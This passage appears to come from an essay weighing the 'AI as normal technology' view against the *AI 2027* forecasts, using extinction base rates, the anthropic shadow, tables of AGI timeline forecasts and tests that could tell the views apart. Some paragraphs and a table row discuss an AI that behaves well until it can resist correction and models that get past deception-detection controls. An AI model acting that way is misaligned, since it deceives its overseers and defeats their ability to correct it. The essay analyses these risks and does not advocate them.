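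The class is also a poor source of base rates. Moas and Neanderthals both died out after meeting modern humans, so many of the extinctions amount to one case. Species that people found useful or couldn't get rid of, such as chickens and rats, became more numerous. People also design AI systems, test them and supply their electricity, and gorillas had no comparable advantages over humans. *AI 2027* can answer that these advantages will shrink as AI becomes more capable, but the history of gorillas doesn't support that forecast.

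### No technology has caused human extinction so far

A common argument for calm is that people have feared many technologies and are still here. How much this shows depends on how many technologies count. Suppose each of n technologies had the same independent chance p of causing extinction. The chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For n technologies, the record rules out only values of p above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95% level. This threshold is 39% for the six technologies in the worked table and 12% for a list of 24, about as many as Lipsey and his co-authors count as general-purpose.

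The record also can't settle the disagreement in the 2022 tournament over the risk of extinction from AI, which superforecasters put at 0.4% and experts at 3%. If each of 24 technologies had carried such a risk, humanity would have had a 91% chance of surviving all of them at the lower figure and a 48% chance at the higher one. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of less than two.

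Even that may be too generous, because survivors always look back on a history without an extinction, whether p was 0.4% or 30%. If a forecaster takes her own survival as given, both probabilities above become 100%, and she can learn nothing about p from the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name.

Some of the historical evidence survives the objection, because people can observe disasters that fell short of extinction. If new technologies often came close to ending humanity, we would expect some to have killed a tenth or half of all people, and none has. The Second World War, the deadliest war, killed about 3% of the world's population. This is decent evidence that technologies like those of the past rarely threaten everyone.

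The past record is much weaker evidence about a system that could behave well until it was able to resist correction, because such a system might cause no small disasters before a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an engineering problem, and think better AI will also make it easier to detect. *AI 2027* predicts that detection and other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman. The past record doesn't show which view is right, since no technology in the worked table scores above 1 for autonomy.

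### Timeline forecasts and their definitions

The forecasts in this table are closer together than they look, because they are about different events. The Metaculus dates come from its July 2026 list of questions on AGI, and OpenAI's come from its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* authors, November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) |
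| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI outperforms people in nearly all jobs | Not for at least 50 years |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a Turing test and three narrower tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI: also passes a long, adversarial Turing test and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
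| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047 |

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' median forecasts were 2028, 2031 and 2031, so the medians in Asterisk had moved two to four years later within seven months. OpenAI's date is a goal, and companies have reasons to announce ambitious ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its panel considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is later than the median shown. However, the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which would point to an earlier date.

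Narayanan and Kapoor think definitions that are easy to meet distort these forecasts. They cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance by 2040. Despite its momentous name, the question is about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and passing those doesn't show that AI can do a professional's job.

### What would tell the two views apart

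Both sides expect high benchmark scores and occasional silly mistakes over the next few years, so neither can count these as evidence for its own view. The following observations are more useful.

| Observation | If AI is a normal technology | If the *AI 2027* authors are right |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the work of AI research | Real-world testing and deployment soon become the bottleneck | Progress speeds up many times over |
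| Agents take on an unfamiliar job | They need a long period of trial and error in each industry | They learn it from about as few examples as a person |
| Hospitals, banks and courts consider letting AI decide | Permission comes slowly, one use at a time | Staff rely on AI well before the rules allow it |
| An agent causes serious damage | Companies reduce its access, and competitors follow | Companies soon restore access to keep up with rivals |
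| AI competes with teams of trained forecasters | It does about as well as they do | It pulls clearly ahead |
| Companies test their controls on more capable models | Detection of deception keeps pace | Models increasingly get past the controls |

The first row matters most because *AI 2027*'s short timelines depend on it. A useful test would compare how long AI takes to reach the same kind of milestone before and after a company automates its research. If nearly full automation barely changes the pace, the case for an imminent explosion becomes much weaker. If the pace rises tenfold, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that hospitals will take decades to change, but they would have much less reason to expect controls to keep up.
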